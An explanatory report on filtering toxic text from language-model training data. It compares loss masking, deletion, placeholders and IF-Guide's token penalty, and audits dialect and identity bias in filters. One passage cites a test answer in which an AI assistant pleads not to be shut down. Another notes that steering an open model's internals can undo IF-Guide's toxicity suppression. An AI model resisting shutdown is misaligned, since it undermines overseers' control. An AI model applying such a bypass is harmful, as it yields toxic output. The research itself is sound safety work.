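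The example shows the risk of missing spans rather than the risk from text around a cut, because GPT-2 did learn to predict the French phrases. The result also depended on many fragments adding up, so a model could learn a good deal from thousands of surviving insults but would learn very little from one surviving leaflet.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used influence functions to approximate how a model's answer would change if its training text contained one more copy of a passage. They studied models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that a passage's influence could come largely from one phrase or sentence.

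They also measured a token's influence as a target separately from its influence as context. For targets, they calculated the effect of giving the token's term in the loss slightly more weight, and for context, the effect of making the token's input signal slightly stronger. In one test, the model completed "Water is composed of" with "hydrogen and oxygen", and the most influential passage they found was about hydrogen cars. In that passage, "water" had the most influence as context and "hydrogen" had the most as a target.

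This matters for keyword filters. Suppose a page names a poison and then lists its ingredients, and the filter masks only the name. The model never learns to write the name, but it still learns to list the ingredients after the name. Wang and colleagues' model likewise learned facts about the invented authors whose names it rarely wrote. To keep the model from connecting the name to the ingredients, a developer would have to mask the ingredients or replace the name with a placeholder.

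Word order matters too. Grosse and colleagues found that a passage had almost no influence unless the words related to the question came before the words related to the answer. This suggests that "The party demanded that the families leave" would help a model say what the party demanded, while "The families had to leave, as the party demanded" would help much less.

In the largest model, some influential passages shared hardly any words with the answer. In one test, the answer was an AI assistant's plea not to be shut down, and the most influential passages included a scene from a novel with a talking computer and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing". If contempt for a group works in a similar way, a large model could learn some of it from pages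 that no toxicity filter would flag.

These estimates describe small changes to a finished model and can miss larger reorganisations during training. The researchers could also search only part of the training text. Within that part, influence was spread over many passages, so a typical answer didn't depend on just a few of them.

### Working out what is missing

Wang and colleagues' Reddit experiment gives the most direct evidence about what the text around a cut teaches. The model trained with the toxic sentences deleted got no better at recognising toxicity, so the replies around an insult evidently taught it little about insults. The history article might teach a model more about what was cut, because a historian explains a leaflet more carefully than forum users explain each other's abuse.

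*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model can infer a fact that is never stated in its training data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away, and no example included the place's real name. With about 5,000 examples per place, the model named the right city 56% of the time. It could also often pick out the local food from dishes of neighbouring countries. The model essentially failed when it was given up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of being fine-tuned on them, so it had probably identified the cities during training.

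The ability was unreliable. The models did poorly at identifying a mixture of two mathematical functions, and the researchers thought 2024 models were unlikely to make such inferences in cases that matter for safety. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) similarly found that models struggled to derive new knowledge from facts they had learned in training, though they could do it easily when the facts were in the prompt. But in *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task given to both, and current models are far more capable than either. The 2024 results are therefore weak evidence that a large model won't infer what was cut.

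The number of hints probably matters too. A famous conspiracy theory has thousands of rebuttals, and a model could reconstruct the theory from them even if a filter cut every direct quotation. The mill town's leaflet may have only one article about it.

A rebuttal can reveal what a filter cut, or it can stop making sense without the missing text. Suppose the leaflet accused the families of poisoning the mill pond. If the historian's next sentence is "Nobody had poisoned the pond, and the families drank from it too", the accusation is easy to infer without the leaflet. That may be a good outcome, because the model is exposed to the accusation only through its rebuttal. If the leaflet used a slur and the historian explains that the word likens people to vermin, the model can learn what the insult meant without learning the word.

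But the historian might have written "None of this was true, and the printer knew it". If the filter replaces the leaflet with a placeholder, "this" refers to a gap, but if it deletes the leaflet without leaving a marker, "this" refers to whatever came before it. If that was a sentence about the mill dismissing forty weavers, the model learns that the dismissals never happened.

Leaving the accusation in and relying on the rebuttal is also risky. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on documents that stated false facts, each with a notice at the top saying it was false. The notices weakened the models' belief in outrageous claims but had little or no effect on their belief in plausible ones. When asked directly, the models could easily tell that the documents were false. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports the somewhat more hopeful result that models absorbed more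 from sources that other training text had shown to be reliable. A rebuttal that supplies the correct facts might also work better than a general warning. Still, a model could come to believe a plausible lie in the leaflet even if the historian calls it a lie.

### Matching the cut to the harm

Loss masking suits passages that are harmful because of their exact wording, such as slurs, private details and threats that a model might imitate. It keeps the page coherent and lets the model learn what the passage means. It probably also suits a false accusation followed by a good rebuttal, since the model learns to predict the rebuttal without learning to repeat the accusation, though nobody has tested this.

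For dangerous knowledge, replacing the text with a placeholder is the better choice, because a model can learn facts from words it reads but isn't trained to predict. The cut should also cover any sentences that restate or explain the dangerous part. If that removes most of the page, the developer might as well discard the whole page.

Deletion is the simplest method and needs no change to the training program. It is safest for passages that nothing else on the page refers to, such as an abusive comment below an article. It is a poor choice for quotations because the surrounding sentences usually depend on them.

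Contempt is harder to pick out with any of these methods when it runs through a whole page. Masking or blanking the worst sentences still lets the model learn to write the milder ones.

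## Which level of filtering makes a model less toxic

Developers filter toxic text mainly so that their models will write less of it. The most direct evidence on whether page or span filters achieve this comes from *IF-GUIDE*, by researchers at Oregon State University, the University of Toronto and Anthropic. They trained small models from scratch, using two page filters and their own token method, also called IF-Guide, and tested all the models on the same prompts. The token method reduced toxicity far more than either page filter. However, most of its advantage seems to come from penalising the model for predicting the tokens it selects, whereas the page filters only remove text.

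### How IF-Guide selects and penalises tokens

The method relies on influence functions, the approximation Grosse, Bae and colleagues used to trace a model's answers to passages in its training text.

1. The researchers took about 20,000 prompts with toxic continuations and 64,000 with harmless ones from the training part of *RealToxicityPrompts*. The Detoxify classifier decided which continuations were toxic.
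2. For each continuation, they computed a gradient, the direction in which to nudge a model's parameters to make that continuation more likely. They averaged these into a toxic gradient, g_tox, and a harmless one, g_safe.
3. They scored every token in the training text by how much training on it would favour the toxic continuations, minus how much it would favour the harmless ones.
4. They selected tokens with scores in the top 1%, along with one neighbour on each side. They began with the stretches of text where high scores were most concentrated and stopped at 20 million tokens, or 2% of the text.
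5. They trained a new model with a penalty for predicting the selected tokens.

The score of token j is

Sⱼ = −(g_tox − g_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓⱼ

Here ∇ℓⱼ is the gradient of the loss on token j, and H, the Hessian, describes how the total loss curves around the model's current parameters. Together they predict how the parameters would shift if token j counted for slightly more in training. Without the subtraction, commas and words like "the" often score highly, probably because they help the model with any kind of text.

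If T is the set of selected tokens, the training loss is

L = Σ ℓⱼ (for j not in T) − λ · Σ ℓⱼ (for j in T)

In the training loss, an ordinary token has a weight of 1 and a selected token has a weight of −λ. Setting λ to 0 gives loss masking. The researchers used λ = 1, which rewards the model equally for predicting an ordinary word well and for predicting a selected insult badly.

### Results for a model with a billion parameters

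The researchers trained four models of 160 million to about 1 billion parameters, each for four passes over a billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. One page filter discarded training examples that contained a word from the list C4 uses. The other discarded examples that Detoxify scored above 0.25. Both replaced the discarded examples with clean text. Each example was a chunk of 2,048 tokens, more than twice the length of an average web page, so these filters may sometimes have discarded a harmless page because it shared a chunk with a flagged one.

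Each model then continued up to 10,000 prompts, 25 times each, and Detoxify scored the results. The table shows expected maximum toxicity (EMT) and toxicity probability (TP) for Pythia-1B. Perplexity is measured on harmless web text, and LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts the last word of a story passage.

| Method | EMT | TP | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.585 | 0.591 | 18.74 | 0.509 |
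| Word list, examples discarded | 0.458 | 0.448 | 18.48 | 0.498 |
| Classifier, examples discarded | 0.375 | 0.357 | 18.58 | 0.491 |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 0.065 | 22.22 | 0.464 |

The classifier filter cut EMT by 36%, and IF-Guide cut it by 80%. The methods ranked in the same order for all four models. Half of the prompts were toxic, which raised all the scores. On harmless prompts, which are closer to what most users type, EMT fell from 0.360 to 0.250 with the classifier filter and to 0.076 with IF-Guide.

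Page filtering left perplexity almost unchanged, while IF-Guide raised it by 19%. The increase was 4% for the smallest model and reached 29% for Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers attribute the increase to the small training set, about a twentieth of the ideal size for the larger models, and expect it to shrink with more text. They didn't test this in pretraining. When they applied the penalty during further training of existing models with up to 12 billion parameters, perplexity rose by at most 6.5%, and EMT still fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.7.

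IF-Guide also reduced implicit toxicity, such as stereotypes and veiled contempt, but only 2.2-fold, compared with fivefold on Detoxify's scores. Pythia-1B's EMT, measured with a different classifier trained to detect implicit toxicity, was 0.548 without filtering, 0.404 with the classifier filter and 0.245 with IF-Guide.

Scoring the training text takes a lot of computation. A 160-million-parameter model took 7.5 hours to score a billion tokens on one high-end GPU. At that rate, scoring a training mix the size of Olmo 3's would take about 44,000 GPU-hours. The researchers consider the method not yet practical at commercial scale.

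### Separating the unit from the treatment

Unlike the page filters, IF-Guide works on tokens instead of whole examples and penalises what it finds instead of removing it. An appendix to *IF-GUIDE* tests some intermediate combinations on a model with 410 million parameters.

| What the researchers did | EMT | TP | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.571 | 0.575 | 20.80 | 0.476 |
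| Discarded examples flagged by Detoxify | 0.356 | 0.334 | 20.60 | 0.464 |
| Penalised examples flagged by Detoxify | 0.272 | 0.211 | 88.43 | 0.169 |
| Filtered out IF-Guide's tokens, no penalty | 0.301 | 0.263 | 20.78 | 0.482 |
| Penalised tokens chosen by a simpler influence score | 0.445 | 0.434 | 21.04 | 0.481 |
| Penalised IF-Guide's tokens | 0.135 | 0.085 | 21.88 | 0.462 |

The "no penalty" version probably used loss masking, because its scores match those of a model trained with λ = 0 in another experiment. However, the paper describes it as filtering tokens out before training, which sounds like deletion.

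Masking tokens instead of discarding examples lowers EMT from 0.356 to 0.301, and adding the penalty lowers it to 0.135. On these figures, about a quarter of IF-Guide's reduction in EMT relative to the page filter comes from choosing tokens and three quarters from penalising them. Masking also didn't worsen perplexity or accuracy, so it is the more attractive option for a developer who needs to avoid weakening the model.

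Even that quarter may not be due to the unit of filtering. The example filter used Detoxify and the token filter used influence scores, so the detector changed along with the unit. A fair test would use Detoxify for both, comparing a model trained with only the flagged sentences masked to one trained without any example that contains a flagged sentence. Each figure also comes from a single training run, so some of the 0.055 difference could be chance.

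How toxic the model ends up depends on the detector. Penalising tokens picked by the simpler influence score left the model more toxic than discarding flagged examples did. The simpler score also worked poorly for filtering whole examples. When the researchers removed up to 10% of examples, starting with the highest-ranked, the toxicity of a 160-million-parameter model fell by at most 10%. Removing half of the examples reduced toxicity by only about a third and made perplexity 21% worse.

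They take this poor result as a sign that filtering isn't enough, because the model can still learn from the remaining toxic text, but it probably reflects a bad ranking more than a limit on what removing pages can do. The Detoxify filter cut the same model's EMT by 39%, from 0.557 to 0.339, with no loss in perplexity.

Penalising whole examples badly damaged the model. Perplexity rose to 88 and the model got only 17% of the LAMBADA passages right, presumably because the penalty also taught it to avoid the ordinary words around the toxic ones. The same penalty on the history article would train the model against 940 tokens of local history. This result is the experiment's best argument for span filtering, because a strong treatment can be safe on a few well-chosen tokens even when applying it to all the surrounding text would ruin the model.

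The result seems sensitive to the choice of tokens. With one neighbour on each side, TP was 0.09, compared with 0.43 with no neighbours and 0.45 with two. The researchers suspect that two neighbours take in too much harmless text. Such a large jump from one extra word on each side is hard to explain, and without repeated runs nobody can tell how much of it is noise. However, when different models did the scoring, they agreed on only about 45% of the selected tokens, yet the resulting models were almost equally non-toxic. The penalty may work mainly by discouraging certain words, in which case it wouldn't have to catch every use of them.

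### Why the penalty needs limits

IF-Guide's penalty has no lower bound, so the training loss keeps falling as the probability of a selected token approaches zero. Lowering that probability from 1% to 0.01% reduces the loss by another 4.6. With λ above 1, training broke down and the models repeated the same tokens endlessly.

Wang and colleagues used a gentler penalty in one version of SLUNG, their method for training on toxic Reddit documents. For a toxic token to which the model gives probability p, the loss is

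−log(1 − p)

The penalty is large when the model gives the token a high probability, p, but close to zero when p is small. Lowering p from 1% to 0.01% reduces the loss by only 0.01, so training does little to push it down further. The penalty still made the model somewhat worse on harmless Reddit text, where perplexity was 17.91, compared with 17.14 for loss masking. Wang and colleagues applied it only to sentences that their classifier was almost certain were toxic, because penalising doubtful ones made the model slightly worse.

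### Other comparisons of pages and spans

No experiment published in 2026 appears to compare page and span filtering for toxicity using the same detector and treatment. Minder and colleagues tested a page filter but no span filter, while Rathi and Radford compared the two levels for filtering medical text.

A small test by Glarou and Jaggi, also on medicine, is the closest in design. They removed medical pages from the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed pages. In one version this step penalised every token on the page, and in others it penalised only the medical tokens. They adjusted the strength of the step so that all versions worsened the model's predictions of general text about equally.

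Glarou and Jaggi measured how well medical knowledge stayed out by counting how much medical text a model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. Penalising whole pages raised this amount to 3.05 times what a model with page filtering alone needed. Penalising only medical tokens raised it to 2.43 or 2.94 times, depending on how they chose the tokens. They think errors in their token labels may explain the weaker result. The token versions mostly did a little less damage to biology.

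Penalising whole pages therefore worked well in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment and badly in *IF-GUIDE*. One likely reason is that Glarou and Jaggi penalised only the most medical pages, which made up 5% of the text and were almost entirely medical, whereas a chunk of OpenWebText that contains an insult is mostly ordinary prose. By this reasoning, a developer could penalise the party's own website page by page, but would have to find the leaflet within the history article before penalising it.

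Wang and colleagues' Reddit experiment comes closest to a direct comparison of the two levels of filtering for toxicity. One of their models never saw the toxic documents, which amounts to page filtering. It wrote less toxic text than any model trained on those documents, even when the toxic sentences in them were deleted, masked or penalised. The researchers ran each method three times, which makes the result more reliable than a single run would.

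But that model also wasn't trained on the harmless sentences in those documents, and its perplexity on harmless Reddit text, 18.78, was higher than the other models'. Some of its lower toxicity may come from training on less Reddit text. This result favours page filtering, while the token-masking result in *IF-GUIDE* slightly favours spans, but neither isolates the effect of choosing pages or spans. Toxic output may depend less on that choice than on how well a filter finds toxic text and what it does with it.

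### What the toxicity scores leave out

The *IF-GUIDE* experiment uses Detoxify to filter the examples, choose the continuations that define toxicity for the token method, and score the finished models. The researchers deliberately used the same classifier for the page filter and the test, to show the filter at its best. The token method has a further advantage, because its toxic continuations come from the same collection as the test prompts, though the two sets don't overlap. On two other sets of prompts, the token method still beat both page filters, but it reduced EMT by a factor of 2.2 to 4.2, compared with 4.2 to 5.5 on the main test.

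A different classifier might not have changed the order. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) found that Detoxify and Perspective rank model outputs almost identically. But both were trained on comments collected by Jigsaw, so they probably make some of the same mistakes.

*Dr. Post-Training* (2026) tested another way to reduce toxicity and scored the same outputs with four classifiers, including the one used as a reward in training. Its best methods beat the standard one on all four, but the size of the advantage varied. For one method, it was about fourfold on one classifier and tenfold on two others. It is therefore reasonable to trust the order of the methods in *IF-GUIDE* more than the claim that one is five times better than another.

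*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that human judgements and automatic scores disagree especially about models that developers have already tried to make less toxic. A model trained to avoid the words that a classifier flags might express the same contempt in other words. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study that relied on Perspective, recommends using several classifiers together with human annotators.

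A model can also get a low score because it writes less. Shao and colleagues' rewritten training text led to shorter output, so they checked for this by counting toxic word stems per thousand tokens, and that rate also fell. In *IF-GUIDE*, the broken models that repeated tokens endlessly scored high instead, with EMT and TP above 0.80. They may have been repeating insults, or Detoxify may give nonsense high scores.

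For extremist text, the length of the continuations is a more serious problem. The models in *IF-GUIDE* wrote at most 20 tokens, about 16 words. That is long enough for an insult, but it is a third of the length of the leaflet and too short for an argument that certain families don't belong in the town. *TriEval* (2026) describes *RealToxicityPrompts* as catching obviously harmful content, in contrast to the subtler statements in ToxiGen. A model could therefore learn to write the party's recruitment page and still get an excellent score.

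### From a base model to a finished assistant

Most of these scores come from base models, which only continue text. Companies usually train a base model further before releasing it as an assistant, and this can change the comparison.

In *IF-GUIDE*, the differences remained after one such correction, DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. The 160-million-parameter model then had an EMT of 0.348 if its training text was unfiltered, 0.233 with the classifier filter and 0.077 with IF-Guide. The researchers didn't turn these models into assistants, but Wang and colleagues did give their own models instruction training. Masking and penalising toxic sentences still gave the best balance between recognising toxic text and not writing it.

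Other results suggest that the choice of filter matters less after post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models largely disappeared after post-training when both had also been trained on extra documents about well-behaved AI, though its tests measured misaligned choices, not toxic language. In Li and colleagues' experiment with 4chan text, the more toxic base model became the less toxic of the two after correction. A company that only offers a finished assistant therefore can't assume that the filter that produces the least toxic base model is the best choice.

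IF-Guide also has a weakness in models that anyone can download. Its developers found a direction in the model's internal activity that separates toxic prompts from harmless ones, then shifted the activity along it. In the unfiltered model, EMT and TP ranged from 0.47 to 0.69 under these shifts. In the model trained with the penalty, shifting one way had no effect, but shifting the other way raised both scores to 1.0. The researchers take this as evidence that the model actively suppresses toxic language. Someone with access to the model's internals could apparently reverse that suppression and get output that Detoxify rates as more toxic than what the unfiltered model produced under either shift.

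## Whose language and topics are lost

Every toxicity filter removes some harmless text, and does so more often for some dialects and subjects than for others. A page-level filter that misjudges one sentence also removes the rest of the page. Most audits of these losses examine page-level filters, and the few that examine single sentences have their own problems.

### Dialect and sexual orientation in C4

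Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with their version that skips the word blocklist, and estimated which varieties of English the list removes.

| Most likely variety of English | Pages the blocklist removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

African American English is a dialect with its own grammar, used by many but not all African Americans and by some other people. The blocklist was almost seven times as likely to remove a page in this dialect as one in White-aligned English.

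Web pages rarely say who wrote them, and the researchers thought it wrong to guess a person's identity. They instead estimated the dialect of the text, using a model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets with known locations. The model links vocabulary to race and ethnicity through US census data. It gives each page four probabilities, one for each variety in the table, and the page counts as the most probable variety. A page with a probability of 0.40 for African American English and 0.10, 0.15 and 0.35 for the other varieties would count as African American English, although the other three add up to 0.60.

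After filtering, 97.8% of C4's pages counted as White-aligned English and 0.07% as African American English. The blocklist explains only part of African American English's low share. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) later put that share at about 0.11% before the blocklist was applied.

The researchers also searched for 22 patterns of words for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. For each pattern they computed the pointwise mutual information between a page mentioning the group and the blocklist removing the page:

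PMI = log [ P(mentioned and removed) / (P(mentioned) × P(removed)) ]

The PMI is 0 if mentioning a word makes no difference to whether the list removes a page. If the list removes 8% of all pages but 40% of those with a certain word, the ratio is 5 and the PMI, its natural logarithm, is 1.6. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the highest PMI, above words for race and ethnicity.

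Many of these removals were correct by the blocklist's own standard. In a sample of 50 removed pages mentioning "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" ones were inoffensive or not sexual. Several of those were about same-sex marriage or dating. The blocklist therefore removes a lot of pornography that uses these words, but it also leaves fewer ordinary pages about gay people in the training data.

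### Websites that quality and language filters discard

Filters that don't look for harm can also change whose writing survives. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and extracted what the owners said about their interests, work and location. They then took another page at random from each website and ran ten common filters on it, six that judge quality and four that detect English.

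The quality classifiers mostly behaved like topic filters. A classifier learns "quality" from reference text that its developers choose, such as Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users link to, and it gives higher scores to pages on the same subjects. With a classifier modelled on the one for GPT-3, removing the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages removed 33% of the pages from home inspectors' websites. Keeping only the top tenth kept 38% of the pages from news correspondents' websites. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five model-based quality filters.

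Nearly all the filters favoured pages by individuals over pages by organisations, partly because company pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive. The researchers had expected the opposite, since organisations can afford editors.

The language filters affected Asian websites most. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from an Eastern Asian website as a page from a Northern European one. Topic explains some of this difference, since 29% of the Eastern Asian websites belonged to a low-scoring group about products and equipment. But pages from Asia still had the lowest English scores of any continent after the researchers controlled for topic and length.

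One cause is that these filters score whole pages. A company in Taiwan may describe itself in English and then in Chinese, and the Chinese paragraphs lower the page's score. A filter that judged each paragraph could keep the English ones. But the detectors also labelled some English paragraphs as foreign when they contained the names of people, products or places outside the English-speaking world, so a paragraph filter would cut those and keep the more generic ones.

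*AboutMe* has no data on race or gender, which few "about" pages state, and it didn't test toxicity filters. It also treats removal as a loss, though Lucy and colleagues point out that some website owners would rather not have their text in a training set.

### Sixteen filters and African American English

Deas and colleagues examined 12 open training corpora and tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality. To test the filters, they compared equal numbers of pages that the tweet-trained model classed as African American English and as White-aligned English, with at least 80% probability in each case. The pages came from RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection. Thirteen of the 16 filters favoured the White-aligned pages. Two of the three exceptions had used Wikipedia as an example of good text.

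African American English makes up 0.18% of pages in RedPajama-v2, 0.12% in Dolma, about 0.03% in FineWeb, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. Selecting FineWeb pages for educational value thus cut the dialect's share to about a thirtieth, a bigger relative drop than C4's blocklist caused.

However, the study also gives good reason to distrust these dialect labels. Three native speakers of African American English, all with training in linguistics, read 1,054 of the C4 texts that the model had assigned to the dialect. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the model had given a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those given a probability above 0.9. Many of the misclassified texts were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

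This affects the comparison of the 16 filters, which used only texts above 0.8. If most of those texts were also keyword lists, a filter should have rejected them. The 42% from Dodge and colleagues has the same problem, since some of the pages it is based on probably weren't in African American English. Deas and colleagues' page counts imply that the blocklist removed 37%, but those counts come from the same model, so they don't resolve the problem.

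The dialect text that survives filtering is an odd sample. At least 12% of the pages labelled as African American English in C4 share passages with hip hop lyrics. Annotators thought that a native speaker was unlikely to have written 51% of the texts with real dialect features. Most of these seemed machine-made, and others came from companies imitating the dialect to advertise. Filtering also changes the grammar in the training text. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common dialect feature before the blocklist was applied and far less common afterwards.

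In a second test, 11 of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of natural conversation in the dialect than lyrics or tweets. The web has few such transcripts, so a developer who wants a model to understand the dialect may gain more from finding them than from adjusting a filter.

### An audit of single sentences

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters on individual sentences from about 100,000 Common Crawl pages: C4's word list, a list of slurs, Dolma's toxicity classifier, and HateBERT, a classifier based on posts from banned Reddit forums. They conclude that filters over-flag transgender people, women and Central Americans, but their detailed figures support this for only one of the four filters.

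| Sentences mentioning | C4's word list | Slur list | Dolma's classifier | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 0.1% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 0.1% |
| Men | 47.3% | 6.0% | 23.5% | 0.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 6.0% | 25.5% | 0.2% |
| Central Americans | 99.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 0.4% |

C4's word list flags women, transgender people and Central Americans at high rates. The other filters flag women and men at about the same rate, transgender people no more often than cisgender people, and Central Americans rarely. However, Dolma's classifier has one large gap, for people questioning their gender, at 50.9%.

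These percentages are also easy to misread, because the researchers computed them only among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. They show which filter flags the most sentences about each group, not how much text about the group is lost. Suppose 10,000 sentences mention one group, and the filters flag 100 of them, 77 through the word list. Another 10,000 mention a second group, and the filters flag 1,000 of them, 485 through the word list. The table would list the word list's rates as 77% and 48.5%, even though it removed 0.77% of all sentences about the first group and 4.85% of those about the second.

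In an earlier study, *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) used a better denominator. They found about 128,000 mentions of people with Wikipedia pages in each of five samples of web text and calculated the share of all those mentions that each filter removed. "Postcolonial" here covers people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Postcolonial men | Western women | Postcolonial women |
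|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Slur list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages linked on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

On this measure, the word list removes more text about women than about men, and so does Dolma's classifier, by a factor of two to three. Perspective, at a strict threshold of 0.8, removes nearly equal amounts of each. The quality filters remove more text about men, and far more text overall than the harm filters do. Yet the Wikipedia-based quality filter kept about nine in ten of the sentences that the harm filters flagged.

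Some of the difference between men and women comes from pornography. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed. The study has no separate figures for transgender people or Central Americans, so the claim that filters remove more text about them is plausible but unproven.

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged. One of these, which Dolma's classifier had flagged, was a plain description of how doctors examine warts. They also wanted to remove some sentences that every filter had passed, including advertisements that sexualised women.

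The researchers deliberately picked many doubtful sentences, on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the 88.5% is not an estimate of how often filters are wrong on the web. The panel was also small, with two students whose agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.46).

Leaving the text in and screening a model's output later wouldn't avoid the problem. The audit included three guardrails, which are models that check what users type and what an assistant answers. All three flagged sentences about transgender people more often than sentences about cisgender people. For Meta's Llama Guard, the rates were 38.1% and 21.5%. The denominator problem described earlier applies to these rates too. The guardrails agreed with C4's word list much more than with the other filters, so they may be reacting to some of the same words.

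### Reclaimed slurs, identity words and biased labels

Some African Americans and gay people use old slurs among themselves as friendly or neutral terms, but a word list removes slurs regardless of who is speaking, so these uses are lost along with the hostile ones. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (October 2026) describes a study of prominent American drag queens on Twitter, in which a toxicity classifier rated many of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Hemphill found that white supremacists often avoid swearing, so a filter for rude words can easily rank the two groups in the wrong order.

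Lists also contain ordinary words such as "sex", which appears in articles about same-sex marriage and sex education. A classifier may learn to treat words such as "gay" and "Muslim" as signs of abuse, because the abusive comments in its training data often name the group they attack.

Much of the dialect bias comes from the people who label the examples. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two large collections of labelled tweets and found that, in both, annotators were more likely to mark a tweet as offensive or abusive if it was in African American English (correlations of 0.42 and 0.35). Classifiers trained on the labels repeated the pattern. One wrongly labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. It also missed more of the toxic tweets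 in White-aligned English, labelling 7.9% of them harmless, compared with 1.1% for African American English.

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on five collections of tweets. Perspective has it too. In an example from Sap and colleagues, it rated "I saw him yesterday" 6% toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, though in African American English the two sentences mean the same thing and neither is rude.

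Most of this research, including *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), identifies dialect with the same tweet-trained model that Deas and colleagues found unreliable on web pages, though it probably works better on tweets. One test used 5.4 million tweets from people who had stated their race, so it didn't depend on that model. A classifier was 1.5 times as likely to label tweets by African Americans offensive as tweets by white people. A real difference in rudeness could explain that gap, but the labelling experiment by Sap and colleagues makes bias the more likely explanation.

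For that experiment, they paid people to rate 1,351 tweets. Without any extra information, 42.5% of the ratings for tweets in African American English said that the tweet could offend someone. For the same tweets, this fell to 33.1% when the instructions named the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked raters to think about the author's likely race. About three quarters of the raters were white, but a more diverse group might not have rated the tweets differently. In a later survey of Americans' attitudes, Sap and colleagues found that raters' own race made no difference to how they judged posts in the dialect. However, raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to see such posts as racist, perhaps because they consider any hint of race racist.

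### From misjudged sentences to lost pages

A small difference in a classifier's error rate per sentence can become a large difference in the share of pages lost. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1.5% of harmless sentences in one dialect and 3% in another, and every page has 30 sentences, all harmless. If the mistakes are independent, a filter that discards any page with a flagged sentence loses 36% of pages in the first dialect (1 − 0.985³⁰) and 60% in the second (1 − 0.97³⁰).

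| Rule | Lost at 1.5% errors | Lost at 3% errors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut each flagged sentence | 1.5% of text | 3% of text | 2.0 |
| Discard pages with one or more flagged sentences | 36% of pages | 60% of pages | 1.6 |
| Discard pages with two or more flagged sentences | 7% of pages | 23% of pages | 3.1 |

Cutting only the flagged sentences keeps nearly all the harmless text in both dialects. If the second dialect made up 1% of the pages before filtering, its share would fall to 0.98% with cutting and to 0.63% under the one-sentence rule, which discards a page if any sentence is flagged. The one-sentence rule also loses more text when pages are longer. For pages of 100 sentences, it loses 78% of the harmless text in the first dialect and 95% in the second.

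A more lenient page rule isn't necessarily fairer. Requiring two flagged sentences to remove a page keeps many more pages in both dialects, but proportionally more in the dialect with fewer errors, so the gap widens from 1.6 times to 3.1 times.

Real mistakes fall on fewer pages than independent ones would, because a writer who uses a reclaimed slur once will probably use it again on the same page. If mistakes always came in groups of three, the one-sentence rule would lose about 14% and 26% of the pages. At the extreme, if a classifier misjudged every sentence on some pages and none on others, cutting sentences and discarding pages would remove the same text. Cutting sentences therefore helps most when mistakes are scattered and least on pages written entirely in dialect, which a classifier is most likely to misjudge throughout.

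A stronger objection to the arithmetic is that it treats all sentences as equal. Cutting sentences keeps the twofold disparity, and the sentences removed are the ones that carry the dialect or name the group. Suppose the mill town's website also has an oral history page, in which a historian introduces the memories of a retired weaver who speaks African American English. A sentence filter is most likely to cut the weaver's own words and keep the introduction. A model trained on the result learns what the historian thought of her but little about how she spoke. Similarly, a filter could keep an article's paragraphs about a gay couple's house and cut the sentence saying that they were a couple.

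The objection is right about which sentences a span filter removes, but that isn't a reason to discard whole pages. The page filter also removes the weaver's words, along with the historian's, and does so on many more pages. Discarding the page is better only if keeping it without the weaver's words would teach the model something worse than leaving it out, for example that people like her had no part in the town's history. Removing one sentence in 30 would rarely have that effect, but it could if a filter made the same cut on thousands of pages.

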